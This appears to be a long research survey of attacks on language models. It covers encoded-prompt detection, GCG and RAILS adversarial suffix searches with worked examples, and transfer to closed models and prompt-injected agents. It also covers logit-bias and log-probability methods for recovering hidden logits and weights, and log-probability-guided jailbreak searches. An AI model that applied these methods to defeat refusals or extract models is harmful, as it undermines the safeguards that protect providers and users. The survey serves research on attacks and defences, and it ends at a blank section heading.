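A filter can detect that a text is encoded without being able to decode it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this with the tokenizer alone. BPE vocabularies have long tokens for most ordinary English words but not for their encoded forms, so the tokenizer splits encoded text into many short tokens. The filter divides the prompt's character count by its token count and flags the prompt if the result falls below a threshold.

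Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, illustrate this with a passage of 613 characters from a famous speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens. After a Caesar shift of 3, the passage still has 613 characters but needs 294 tokens:

613 / 128 = 4.79 and 613 / 294 = 2.09

The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the cipher. The calculation adds almost no computing time because the text has to be tokenized anyway. Each tokenizer needs its own threshold. The best values were 2.69 for Qwen 3, 2.71 for Llama 3.2 and 2.81 for Gemma 3.

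The team tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and on versions of each in Base64, binary, leetspeak, a Caesar shift and reversed text. The filter classified between 99.1% and 99.8% of them correctly, depending on the encoding and the tokenizer.

With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter's accuracy was 99.6% for each of four encodings, probably because it caught practically every encoded prompt and its errors were ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged. If so, it flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts, since they made up half of each comparison. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary English prompts a day would get about 8,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if the filter only sends prompts for a closer check, but it is a lot if the filter blocks them outright.

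Source code would probably cause more false alarms, but the study does not test it separately. If a tokenizer split the 11-character line "a[i]+=b[j];" into seven tokens, the average would be about 1.6 characters per token, well below every threshold. Programs also contain long identifiers, keys and images in Base64 for legitimate reasons. A coding assistant would need a different threshold or an exemption for code.

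The filter did much worse at telling encoded text from ordinary Chinese and Arabic, where even normal text has few characters per token. To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. Each of these tokens decodes to at least one character of its own, so together they decode to more characters than the text contains. The Chinese for "How are you?" has three characters and becomes six tokens, so the ratio of decoded length to original length is at least 2. For Latin letters, the ratio is 1. The ratio identifies text in other scripts, but Zychlinski and Kainan did not test ciphers applied to such text.

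The remedy may not help with less common languages that use the Latin alphabet. Zulu, for example, would pass the second test as ordinary Latin text, but a tokenizer trained mostly on English may split its words into short pieces. If "ngiyabonga" ("thank you") became four tokens, it would average 2.5 characters per token, and GPT-4o's threshold would flag it.

The filter can also miss encoded requests. Word substitution, the best single cipher in the tests by Handa and colleagues, produces ordinary words, so its average number of characters per token should be normal. A short encoded passage in a long prompt can also barely change the average. If 1,000 tokens of English average 4.8 characters and 50 tokens of Base64 average 2, the whole prompt averages 4.67. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window that checks a few tokens at a time. This would detect the Base64, but it could also flag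 names, numbers and web addresses in ordinary prompts.

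## Gradient-searched suffixes and their transfer to closed models

A searched suffix is a string, usually close to gibberish, added after a harmful request to make a compliant reply more likely. The request itself stays in plain words, whereas a cipher disguises it. The best-known search is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The search needs a model's weights, but some of the suffixes it found on open models also worked on closed ones such as GPT-3.5. Results from 2026 studies conflict on how often this still happens.

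### One replacement in numbers

The attacker first chooses the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the topic. Each suffix then has a loss

L = −log P(opening | request, suffix)

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. Adversarial tokenization maximises the same kind of probability, but it can only re-cut a fixed text, while GCG can put any token in the suffix.

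That freedom makes the search large. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, used a common set-up with a suffix of 20 tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so an attacker could change one token of such a suffix in about 640,000 ways. Running the model on every version would take far too long, so GCG estimates all of them at once from the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, e_i the embedding of the token that is there now, and e_v the embedding of a possible replacement. Then, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TAO-Attack*,

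change in loss ≈ g · (e_v − e_i)

Suppose the model that refuses poems about penguins has embeddings with two values each instead of several thousand. One position in the suffix holds "!", whose embedding is (1, 1). The loss is 6.9, so the opening "Here is a poem" has a probability of 0.001. The gradient at that position is (−2, 1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
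|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | (4, 4) | −3 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| rhyme | (2, 1) | −2 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| sea | (1, 0) | −1 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| ice | (0, 1) | +2 | 8.9 | Not tested |

The attacker keeps the three replacements with the best estimates and runs the model on each. The word "table" had the best estimate but makes the loss worse, because the estimate is linear and reliable only for embeddings close to the current one. The best replacement is "rhyme", which raises the probability of the opening from 0.001 to about 0.004. The next step starts from the new suffix.

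In Wertheizer and colleagues' set-up, each step of the search shortlists 256 replacements for each position, draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlists, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, the search tests 256,000 candidates.

Xu, Li and colleagues object to how GCG ranks replacements, because a large step in a poor direction can outrank a small step in a good one. In the example, the move to "table" is only loosely aligned with the direction of steepest descent (a cosine of 0.32), while the move to "rhyme" is closely aligned (0.89). Their method first filters candidates by direction, then considers step size.

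### Which steps need the weights

The attacker needs the model's weights only to compute the gradient that produces the shortlist. Testing the candidates requires only the probability of the chosen opening, which anyone with the model's logits can calculate. If a random shortlist worked as well, grey-box access would be enough.

Two studies suggest that random token replacement works about as well as gradient search. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, which replaces tokens at random and keeps the best result. With the same suffix length and number of model runs, a basic version succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 45% for the gradient-based GCG, a difference within the margin of error. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) makes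 a similar comparison on Qwen3-4B, where random replacement succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%.

Having a model's weights is still a large practical advantage. It lets an attacker run a quarter of a million tests in private and read the probability that the model will begin its response with any given text. Some closed models' APIs return enough numbers to guide a search on the target itself, but the provider can then count, charge for and notice every test.

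Choosing well among the candidates helps the full version of RAILS more than the gradient helps GCG. GCG's loss covers only the opening of the reply, and a model can write "Sure, here is" and then refuse. RAILS therefore records every candidate it tests and, at the end, picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from random points in the search. It generates full replies to these on the attacker's own copy, then sends the target up to twenty of the prompts whose replies a classifier rated harmful. This selection and a stricter loss together raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 42% to 80%.

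### From token numbers to text and back

GCG produces a list of token IDs, so an attacker with text-only access has to decode them into a string, which the server's tokenizer may split into different tokens.

In the made-up vocabulary from the start, for example, if a search settles on the tokens to / get / her, they decode to "together", which the BPE tokenizer splits into to / ge / the / r. The model then receives a sequence that the search never tested. The same can happen when the last letters of the request merge with the first letters of the suffix.

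Hofer and colleagues avoid this with a filter. For each candidate sequence t, they check that

encode(decode(t)) = t

and discard it if the two sides differ. They also allow only printable ASCII characters, the basic letters, digits and symbols of an English keyboard, since software that passes data between programs may alter others. The filter narrows the search but lets the result survive a text-only interface.

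It guarantees this only for the tokenizer that the attacker used. Another model may split the string differently. Nurlanov and colleagues tokenized their suffixes with the tokenizers of six models and found that, on average, 81 to 84% of the tokens in one model's split also appeared in another's. The splits for Qwen, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were almost identical, because Qwen's and Llama 3's vocabularies are derived from OpenAI's. The splits for Llama 2 and GPT-4 shared about 85% of their tokens, although only 54% of Llama 2's vocabulary appears in GPT-4's.

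Re-tokenizing a suffix with an unrelated tokenizer changes about three in every twenty tokens. This could ruin the suffix if every token mattered, but many suffixes found by search contain recognisable fragments of instructions, such as a demand for a certain format or persona. A whole word is likely to remain readable to the target model however its tokenizer splits it.

### Why weights do not guarantee success

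An attacker who has the weights and avoids the tokenizer problem can still fail. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, GCG with the same settings succeeded on 77 of 100 harmful requests against Mistral 7B and on 5 of 100 against Llama 3 8B. They attribute the difference to Meta's safety training.

Other 2026 studies ran GCG on some of the same models. *TAO-Attack* and *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) include it as a baseline. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested five open models of about seven billion parameters.

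| Target | Wertheizer and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues | Xu, Li and colleagues | Eddoubi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 80% | 98% | 91% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23% | 52% | 54% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B or 3.1 8B | 5% | 56% | – | – |

All four studies found Mistral easy to attack and Llama 2 harder. Their results for Vicuna differ so widely that at least one must reflect the experiment more than the model. The 5% figure is the outlier. The study that reported it also gives 17% for Vicuna in its table of transfer results, which is the source of its Llama 2 figure. In another of its tests, which used a different implementation of GCG, a defence lowered Vicuna's rate by 32 percentage points, so the rate must have been at least 32% without it.

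Some of the gap comes from the number of suffixes each team tested. Jeong and colleagues tested many intermediate suffixes during the search, using GPT-4 to check the replies and stopping at the first harmful one. Wertheizer and colleagues apparently tested only the finished suffix.

The methods of judging success also differ. With GPT-4 as the judge, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Qwen 2.5, but the rate fell to 68% after people checked the replies. Wertheizer and colleagues used a stricter automatic procedure that removes gibberish first, because the classifier WildGuard alone had labeled 71 of 100 garbled replies harmful. Their procedure missed 28% of the harmful replies in a benchmark, which would lower the measured success rates somewhat but not enough to explain a drop from 80% to 5%.

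Llama 3's low score is also weak evidence that the model is safe from searched suffixes, because a better search may succeed where GCG fails. RAILS succeeded on 92.7% of requests against Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.0% for GCG in earlier work that the RAILS paper cites. TAO-Attack, which also penalises openings that lead to a refusal, reached 100% on Llama 2, where GCG reached 54%.

### From a small open model to frontier agents

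Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot search on the target. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer with prompt injection against AI agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, calendars, bank accounts and chat. The planted text, for example in an email, was a plain instruction with 15 searched tokens before it and 15 after it. An attack counted as a success only if the software confirmed directly that the agent had carried out the instruction, for example by sending a particular message.

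The search used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and the tokens it found were then tested on seven other models. The transfer test used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, and for each one the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. A "single" search targeted one combination, and a "universal" search looked for one set of tokens that would work on many.

| Target | Single | Universal |
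|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks kept between about a third and three quarters of their original success rate. On models outside the family, they almost stopped working, even though the selection of tasks favoured the attacker. Across all 80 combinations in the study, GCG succeeded only about 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself.

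The transfer rates within the family probably overstate what the searched tokens contribute, because the planted text also contains the plain instruction and the rates are not adjusted for its effect. The instruction alone had worked about 25% of the time in the chat environment and 20% in banking, though almost never in the other two environments.

The Qwen3 models share a tokenizer and much of their training, so this test cannot show which made the attacks transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues help separate the two factors by testing suffixes from each of 19 open models on all the others. Zephyr, a retrained version of Mistral 7B, answered 56% of harmful requests with Mistral's suffixes but 67% with those from Llama 2 or Qwen, which use different tokenizers. Sharing a tokenizer with Mistral evidently did not make Zephyr more vulnerable to Mistral's suffixes.

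In that comparison, the choice of target mattered much more than the choice of source. Llama 3 answered at most 1% of the requests, whichever model the suffixes came from, while NeuralChat, another relative of Mistral, answered between 60% and 82%. The suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 1% of requests against Llama 3 itself but on 73% against NeuralChat, so a good search is unlikely to explain their success there. NeuralChat may refuse so weakly that almost any odd string is enough. It may also answer the requests without a suffix, but the table has no results for plain requests.

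This complicates the explanation that Wertheizer and colleagues prefer, that suffixes transfer between models with similar internal representations. They measured similarity by how alike two networks arrange the same harmful prompts in their vector spaces. Within a family, similarity and transfer rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That figure leaves out one Mistral relative, which they excluded because it resisted its relatives' suffixes, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.78. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes transferred slightly less between more similar models. Similarity may well help suffixes transfer within a family, but it does not explain why they transfer from one family to another.

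### RAILS and the search across several tokenizers

Attackers can try to improve transfer by searching on several models at once, in the hope that a suffix that works on all of them will work on others. With GCG this is awkward if the models have different vocabularies, because the gradient gives one score for each vocabulary entry at each position. Llama 2 has 32,000 entries and Qwen has 151,643, and they may split the suffix into different numbers of tokens, so the scores can't simply be added.

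RAILS avoids the problem because it does not use gradients. It changes a token at random, decodes the result to text, and lets each source model tokenize that text for itself. The combined loss is

L = Σ_j w_j · L_j(Tokenize_j(text), opening)

where the weight w_j grows for models that the attack has not yet beaten. Every candidate makes the trip through text before the search scores it.

Nurlanov and colleagues tried the finished suffixes on three closed models: the late 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a classifier to judge the replies and allowed the attacker up to twenty prompts per request.

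| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

These rates are far higher than those Hofer and colleagues reported. The best result on each target comes from a group of source models, which supports searching on several at once.

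The study goes further and calls tokenizer variety the key driver of transfer. Its main evidence is that the success rate on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0%, which it attributes to adding models with different tokenizers, such as Llama 3. But the detailed results show that Llama 3 replaced Llama 2. The swap also lowered the success rate by about 22 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and about 10 on Gemini. It hardly changed the variety of tokenizations, because Llama 2 shares a tokenizer with Vicuna and Llama 3 splits these suffixes just as Qwen does. The group of models therefore had two ways of splitting the text both before and after the swap.

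The rise is also small in absolute terms. All the rates in the table are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would mean that successes rose from five to nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The single-source results also provide little evidence that tokenizers limit transfer. Qwen and Llama 3 split the suffixes the same way as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Llama 2 and Vicuna split them differently. Yet suffixes from the two pairs have nearly the same average success rate on GPT-3.5 (61% and 60%) and the same average on GPT-4 (12.2%).

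The best opposing evidence comes from pairs of source models. Suffixes found using Llama 2 and Qwen together succeeded on 46.3% of requests to Gemini, compared with 34.1% for suffixes found using Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a tokenizer. But the gap is only about five requests, and the second pair also has less variety in training because Vicuna is a retrained Llama 2.

Suffix length had a clearer effect. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, while those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that long suffixes adapt too closely to one model.

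### Why the reported transfer rates disagree

SlotGCG at first appears to support the optimistic side. It spreads the searched tokens through the request instead of putting them all at the end, choosing the positions that get the most attention when the model starts its reply. In a short trial with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, the end was never the best position. Across six open models, spreading the tokens this way raised GCG's average success rate from 66.7% to 80.0%.

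To test transfer, Jeong and colleagues used 50 requests to search for one set of tokens on Vicuna 7B, then applied it to 388 other requests. GPT-4 judged the replies. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate rose from 3.1% with ordinary GCG to 50.8% with SlotGCG. On GPT-4o it rose from 0.0% to 1.8%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.0% to 3.6%. They also added their method to three variants of GCG, and no combination exceeded 6.7% on GPT-4o or on either of the two newer Gemini models.

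This is the most useful comparison for explaining the disagreement, because it changed only the target and kept the same requests, tokens and judge. The rate fell from 50.8% to 1.8%, so the target alone can account for a gap as wide as the one between RAILS and the agent study. RAILS's highest rate was on GPT-3.5, and the agent study tested no closed model from before 2025.

The tasks also differ. A harmful answer can contain mistakes and still satisfy a judge, while an agent has to call the right tool with the right details. Hofer and colleagues saw this difference in another attack, where they had GPT-5-mini rate the agent's first response. On Qwen3-4B, the agent carried out the attacker's task in only 52.3% of the cases that GPT-5-mini rated as successes, so a study that relied on such a judge would have reported almost twice the true success rate.

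A third difference is the number of attempts counted. Hofer and colleagues average over all runs, while RAILS allows up to twenty prompts per request. Even one extra attempt can matter. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried suffixes optimized on Llama 2 against Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests with the suffix in its usual position, and on 73% when they also tried the same tokens in front of the request and counted either success. Against Llama 2, suffixes from other models still succeeded at most 1% of the time.

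More attempts probably also help explain the highest recent figure for GPT-4o. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three open models. The generator writes a new suffix in about 0.04 seconds, without running a search for each request. It succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% to GPT-4o, but a request counted as a success if any of several generated suffixes worked. If each suffix had an independent 0.6% chance of working, a hundred would reach 45%. But SALSA more than doubled the result of the best rival method with the same number of samples, so its suffixes do seem better than average.

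The evidence therefore suggests that any single attempt to transfer a suffix to closed models since GPT-4o is unlikely to succeed, though an attacker can partly make up for this by trying many suffixes. Doing so takes little computing time but is easy to notice, since each failed attempt sends the provider a harmful request in plain words followed by gibberish.

Gibberish is also easy to filter. Jeong and colleagues tested a filter that measures perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts the text, and it stopped every GCG and SlotGCG attack. A filter set to block no more than 5% of real users' prompts is less reliable. When Nurlanov and colleagues tested one on Llama 2, GCG still succeeded 14% of the time and RAILS 38%.

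### What else the weights allow

Someone who holds a model's weights has little need of a suffix to get harmful answers from it. They can retrain the model on examples of compliance or edit its internals so that it seldom refuses, and the change applies to every request without a new search. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's vector space. A developer can use such a direction to strengthen refusals, as Wertheizer and colleagues do in their defence, but someone else with the weights can weaken it.

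Their transfer results indirectly suggest how much retraining can change a model's resistance to attack. With suffixes from the same 19 source models, NeuralChat answered 60 to 82% of harmful requests and Hermes-2 answered 8 to 19%, although both belong to the Mistral family. The gap shows that a family's original weights do not determine its models' resistance, though neither result measures a deliberate attempt to remove refusals.

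Defences built into the weights mainly protect models that a developer or company runs for others. *AnchorRep* trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from how another model represents them, using only 30 such prompts and no suffixes. On Mistral, this reduced the success rate from 36.6% to 1.1% across 2,000 suffix attacks, nearly all from other models. But it would not stop someone who downloaded the protected weights from retraining them.

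Suffixes are most useful to an attacker against a model that someone else runs. If that model is a hosted copy of an open-weight model, a suffix that survives re-encoding does not have to transfer to a different model, but a guard model may still block it. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, GCG and SlotGCG each had a success rate of 16% when Llama Guard 3 was in place.

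## Log-probabilities and logit bias in APIs

Many APIs have kept a model's weights secret while giving callers access to numbers from its last step through two features. One returns log-probabilities, usually only for the K most probable next tokens. The other, logit bias, lets the caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the software turns them into probabilities. Developers use log-probabilities to estimate how confident a model is, and logit bias to ban a word or force a choice between a few answers. An attacker can combine the two features to reconstruct part of the network, and can use log-probabilities to guide a prompt search without the weights that GCG needs.

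### Recovering hidden logits

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and its API returns log-probabilities for the top two. The caller prompts the model to name a bird. The logits, which the caller does not receive, are 5 for "penguin", 3 for "ostrich", 2 for "robin" and −1 for "teapot".

The caller picks the top token, "penguin", as a reference R and adds a large bias B to another token i. The API then returns

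y_i = z_i + B − log Z  and  y_R = z_R − log Z

where z stands for the original logits and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the biased logits. The caller doesn't know Z, but it drops out on subtraction:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

| Bias | What the API returns | Difference from "penguin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | penguin −0.17, ostrich −2.17 | ostrich: 2.17 − 0.17 = 2 |
| 10 on "robin" | robin −0.001, penguin −7.001 | robin: −7 + 10 = 3 |
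| 10 on "teapot" | teapot −0.02, penguin −4.02 | teapot: −4 + 10 = 6 |

If the reference token is not near the top, the caller can give both tokens the same bias. The bias then cancels too, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their original logits.

Three queries are enough to find every difference between logits in this four-token vocabulary, but not the logits themselves, because adding 100 to all four would leave every probability unchanged.

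This method comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The paper's printed formula subtracts B instead of adding it, which must be a mistake. At the time, OpenAI's API returned the top five log-probabilities, so each query could compare four tokens with the reference. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

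Stricter APIs slow the attack down without stopping it. Suppose the API returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Applying that bias to token t takes a little probability away from t, and the top token gains some of it. If the top token's log-probability is y before the change and y′ after it, the probability of t is

p_t = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

With "robin", y is −0.1719 and y′ is −0.1451, which gives a probability of about 4.2%. The method is imprecise for unlikely tokens, because they barely change the top token's probability.

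An API that returns no log-probabilities still reveals which token scored highest. The caller can raise the bias on "teapot" until it replaces "penguin" in the reply, and the bias needed equals the difference between their logits, which is 6 here. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, searching for this threshold one token at a time took ten queries per logit, searching for many tokens' thresholds at once took 3.7, and their top-five method took 0.25.

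### From logits to the last layer

A language model computes its logits in a final matrix multiplication,

z = W · g

where g is the network's last hidden vector, with h values, and W has one row for each vocabulary entry. These rows are the output embeddings that under-trained tokens leave in a poor state. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the logits can vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests.

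Suppose the bird model has h = 2, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). One prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 1) and so the logits (1, 1, 2, 1). Another produces (2, 0) and the logits (2, 0, 2, 4). A third produces (3, 1) and the logits (3, 1, 4, 5), which are the sum of the first two logit vectors. Any other prompt the attacker tries will also give a linear combination of those two vectors.

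In general, n logit vectors placed side by side form a matrix Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, meaning the number of its columns that are independent of each other, is at most h. The attacker therefore collects logits for more than h prompts and applies a singular value decomposition,

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The singular values in Σ measure how much the data varies in each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, h of them would be above zero and the rest would be zero. Real models round their numbers, so the attacker looks for the point where the values drop sharply. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. Relative logits are enough for this because subtracting the reference token's logit is also linear.

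The decomposition also gives most of W, since

U · Σ = W · G

for some unknown h × h matrix G. The attacker can't remove G by asking more questions. If a developer multiplied every hidden vector by an invertible matrix S and changed W to W · S⁻¹, the logits would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues prove that an ambiguity of this kind remains for all the common transformer designs.

They tested the attack on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission.

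| Model | Hidden size h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To find h, the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens, while finding W requires logits for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the matrix only for ada and babbage. After they fitted G, the typical error in a weight was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

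The attack was cheap and accurate, but it recovered only one layer. Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend it to the layers below and saw no immediate practical consequences. Someone planning a jailbreak would gain little, because a gradient search over prompts needs gradients through the whole network. A competitor would learn the model's width, which often indicates its total size.

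OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the team told them about the attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports that logit bias no longer affects the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returns. This breaks the subtraction step, but the slower threshold search remains possible as long as the bias still affects which token is chosen. The team's other suggestions included replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, adding noise to the logits and refusing queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. The team estimates that having both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

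### What rounding reveals

In exact arithmetic, none of these methods can find a constant added to every logit, because subtraction removes it. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that floating-point arithmetic can reveal this constant, even if the API returns only the chosen token.

Computers store most numbers to a fixed count of significant digits, so the steps between large numbers are coarser than those between small ones. A machine that keeps three significant decimal digits, for example, has steps of 0.01 between 1 and 10 and steps of 0.1 between 10 and 100. In this example, the caller adds 0.20 to the logit for "penguin" and 0.53 to the logit for "ostrich", and ties go to "penguin".

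| Original logits | "penguin" + 0.20 | "ostrich" + 0.53 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.80 and 9.50 | 10.0 | 10.03, stored as 10.0 | penguin |
| 9.30 and 9.00 | 9.50 | 9.53 | ostrich |

Without a bias, the two models give the same probabilities, because both logits in the second pair are 0.50 lower. In exact arithmetic, the total for "ostrich" would be 0.03 higher both times. The replies differ only because of rounding, so the caller can infer from them which side of 10 the totals fell on.

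The 32-bit format that Chen and Gong study keeps 24 binary digits, and the gap between neighboring values doubles at every power of two. Their attack first uses two queries to identify the most probable token and the runner-up, then finds the exact logits of two tokens in four stages.

First, a binary search finds the smallest bias that makes the runner-up win, in at most 23 queries. This gives the gap between the logits to within one step, because the attacker doesn't yet know which token wins a tie. Three more queries near a power of two show which one does. The attacker then gives the tokens biases that make their totals equal and adds one tiny step to the token that loses ties. This step always decides the winner when the totals are below the power of two, but above it, rounding sometimes removes the step, in a pattern that repeats every four positions. Up to three queries find the logit's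 place in this pattern, and a second binary search of at most 21 queries finds its exact value.

23 + 3 + 3 + 21 = 50

Including the two initial queries, the total is 52. For negative logits, the recovery takes at most 47 queries plus the same two. No method that relies on yes-or-no replies could guarantee success in fewer than 46 queries, so the attack is close to optimal.

The bound depends on the server always choosing the top token, breaking ties the same way and adding each bias in a single rounded step. It also depends on the logits staying identical from one query to the next and on the attacker knowing their approximate range.

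The last assumption does not always hold in practice. Chen and Gong tested eleven public models from seven families, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. When they assumed one range per model, the attack recovered 504 of 704 logit pairs exactly, got 103 wrong and gave no answer for the rest. It recovered every pair inside the assumed range. In a test on saved logits, searching many ranges and switching to other tokens raised the total to 632, with no wrong answers. Such a search needs far more than 52 queries, and averaged 2,428 on one model.

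Searching only two ranges recovered Qwen3-0.6B's logits for all 128 inputs on each of three open-source serving programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), with about 118 calls per input.

The researchers also extracted the output layer of a miniature model with 260,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. Using token replies alone, they recovered a component shared by every row of W, which can't be determined from relative logits. Each input took about 14,300 replies, and more than 98% of those were used to find the relative logits, the older part of the extraction. The new step adds few replies but doesn't reduce the number needed for the older part.

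Chen and Gong ran all their tests on machines they controlled, not on a live commercial service. One of their results suggests that a busy service would be harder to attack. Changing the batch size for the same input shifted the logits slightly, by up to five of the smallest possible steps. The attack still worked at each batch size, but in 15 of 16 cases it found different values at batch size 1 and batch size 4. A commercial server groups requests from many customers, so its batch size may change between queries.

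The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −0.30, and the caller can no longer tell them apart. Many programs already subtract the maximum to prevent overflow, but doing so after adding the bias doesn't remove the difference. In a controlled test with 38,968 comparisons, shifted copies of the same logits led to different replies 2,578 times. Subtracting before the bias reduced this count to zero, while subtracting afterwards left it unchanged.

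The fix had little effect on normal use. It changed no replies in 9,216 tests with random biases, and 369 of 3,168 replies in tests that made two tokens almost equally likely. But it hides only the amount common to all the logits. A caller who can set logit bias can still recover the differences between logits, which determine every probability.

### Searching for a prompt with log-probabilities

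For jailbreaks, log-probabilities are more useful for guiding the search for prompts than for recovering the model's weights. An attacker can see from a refusal that a prompt failed, and can use log-probabilities to measure by how much. Andriushchenko and colleagues used log-probabilities in 2024 to search for suffixes without gradients.

The attack places the harmful request in a template of rules about how to reply, then adds a 25-token suffix. A search makes small random changes to the suffix and keeps those that make the reply more likely to open with "Sure", as the later search for invisible suffixes does. It can run for 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times. For hard requests, the search starts from a suffix that has already worked on an easier one.

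Returning only the top 20 log-probabilities did little to hinder the attack, because a suitable prompt usually brings "Sure" into the top 20. Earlier attacks used logit bias in this kind of search, but they stopped working on OpenAI's models when the company changed how bias affects log-probabilities.

The table gives success rates on 50 requests from AdvBench. A reply counted only if GPT-4 gave it 10 out of 10.

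| Model | Source of log-probabilities | Template alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Own copy | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Own copy | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | Own copy | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | API | 72% | 100% |

This is probably the attack that *SoK* calls LLM-Adaptive, since its code repository has almost the same name. If so, LLM-Adaptive needs only grey-box access.

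The search clearly helped on GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models, but the template also accounts for some of the overall results. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and searching from it hardly helped. The 72% in the table comes from a new template written for that model. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the standard template with search reached 12%, while a different template without search reached 90%. Log-probabilities can guide small improvements, but they did not let the search recover from a poor starting template.

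The API's log-probabilities were also noisy. When the team sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, the first token's log-probability varied. The search could therefore keep a useless change because noise made it look helpful, or reject a good one. It still succeeded on 48 of the 50 requests, so the noise offered at most modest protection.

Anthropic did not return log-probabilities for Claude, which prevented the search from running on it but did not stop other attacks. Prompts that the team had developed on GPT-4 never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, but they succeeded on 96 to 100% of requests to Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are much higher than those for most transferred GCG suffixes, although the template included in the prompts may account for most of the success. Prefilling the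 start of the reply, which Anthropic then allowed, required no search and had a measured success rate of 100% on every Claude model in the study. The rate for Claude 2.1 is too high because GPT-4 wrongly judged many of that model's replies to be successful attacks.

### What the APIs offered in late 2026

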